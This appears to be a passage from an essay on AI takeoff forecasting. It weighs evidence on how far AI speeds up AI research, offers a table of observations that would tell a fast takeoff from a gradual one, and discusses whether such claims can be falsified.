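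Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April 2026, raised the estimated chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. The earlier expectation was that models could manage software tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests when the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas, but the true figure seemed to be around 20 times. In attempts to automate research projects, however, the models still showed poor judgement, which was improving more slowly than their other skills.

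Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR put the total speed-up at Anthropic at about 2, with AI responsible for perhaps 1.7. By Greenblatt's own formula, his forecast implied a labour uplift of between 1.4 and 2, while METR's figures imply about 3.7. His forecast now looks too low, though it may prove nearly right, since METR would not have been surprised by a total of 1.3.

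Greenblatt's miss may have happened because models are more capable than he thought, in which case the milestones will come sooner but the takeoff needn't be any faster. Or a given level of capability may speed up research more than he thought, which would mean stronger feedback. In April, Redwood Research considered what he should conclude if uplift at Anthropic really was 4×, close to the figure that METR's estimate now implies. His median for an automated coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away. Nearly all of that change would come from thinking that AI was further along, rather than from expecting faster progress afterwards.

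Cotra draws a stronger conclusion from METR's report: if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A gradualist can accept everything METR measured and still reject the assumption that the acceleration compounds.

### Which results would separate the two views

The table below rates how useful different results would be for telling a fast takeoff from a gradual one. The ratings, in the last column, are rough and apply only if the result is reliable.

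| Possible observation | If takeoff will be fast | If progress will be gradual | How well it separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model gets higher scores | Expected | Expected | Hardly at all |
| AI leads a larger share of research | Expected | Expected, with people still limiting the rest | A little |
| Researchers report no bottleneck for the coming year | Expected | Quite likely, since bottlenecks may appear later | A little |
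| Small experiments keep predicting what works in the largest models | Probably necessary | Possible | Moderately |
| Uplift keeps rising but the pace of progress does not | Unlikely for long | Expected by Lambert | Well, after several generations |
| On an equal budget, each new AI is better than the last at making the same improvement | Expected | Likely once or twice, then fading | Well, if it continues |
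| Progress keeps accelerating after compute stops growing | Expected in a software-only takeoff | Unlikely | Very well |
| AI does all AI research for a year and the pace hardly changes | Very unlikely | Quite possible | Very well |
| World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Unlikely | Expected by Christiano | Very well, but late |

The outcome described in the third row has already occurred. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is evidence against a stall in 2027, but it is compatible with Erdil's doubt that the feedback would last.

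Companies could choose to produce most of the better evidence, because it depends on holding compute constant or comparing old and new models on the same job. The results they publish most often are in the first two rows.

### Whether a fast takeoff can be tested beforehand

A workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concluded that it will be hard to use evidence to decide between the two views in advance. *Underdetermination at the frontier*, an essay on the workshop's report, describes how each side can explain away results that don't seem to fit its view. If models are clumsy with a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects fast progress can blame the software tools and predict that better ones will soon fix the problem. If AI takes over more research tasks, someone who expects slow progress can say that those tasks were unusually easy to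 specify and check.

The essay compares this with the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier's work. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and astronomers found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, he proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and Newton's theory was wrong. Protecting a theory with an extra assumption can therefore be reasonable, and nobody could tell beforehand which of the two assumptions would fail.

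Both of Le Verrier's assumptions, though, gave astronomers a place to look. The claim that the threshold must be higher offers nothing comparable to check unless someone says how much higher. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out, and the bare claim that some future advance will set off an explosion rules out no intermediate result. The claim that a bottleneck will eventually appear has the same defect.

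Evidence can still make such a claim less likely, as the LessWrong commenter accepts. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a threshold exists, and that it is equally likely to be at any of the next ten levels of capability. If AI passes five levels without a takeoff, the chance falls to 33%, and after nine, to 9%. Someone who spread the same 50% over the next hundred levels would still be at 49% after five. The second view is much harder to refute, but at the start it gives only a 0.5% chance of a takeoff at the next level, compared with 5% for the first, so it provides little reason to think a takeoff is close.

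Some claims can be tested only when the answer is no longer very useful. When Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed a bet on economic growth, Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky could win if the economy grew 50% in one year after growing less than 10% the year before. Christiano found this unsatisfying because Yudkowsky would be paid only just before the end. He wrote, "I don't think worldviews usually get falsified so much as modestly undermined."

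Current versions of the fast-takeoff view are easier to disprove. The LessWrong commenter's claim has a time limit, because if AI companies earn enough to buy a hundred times as much compute, any later explosion will no longer be clearly software-only. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's automation index to forecast that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. If that happened, and progress on a fixed amount of compute was no faster a year later, the argument that automated research leads quickly to an explosion would have failed for AI at that level.
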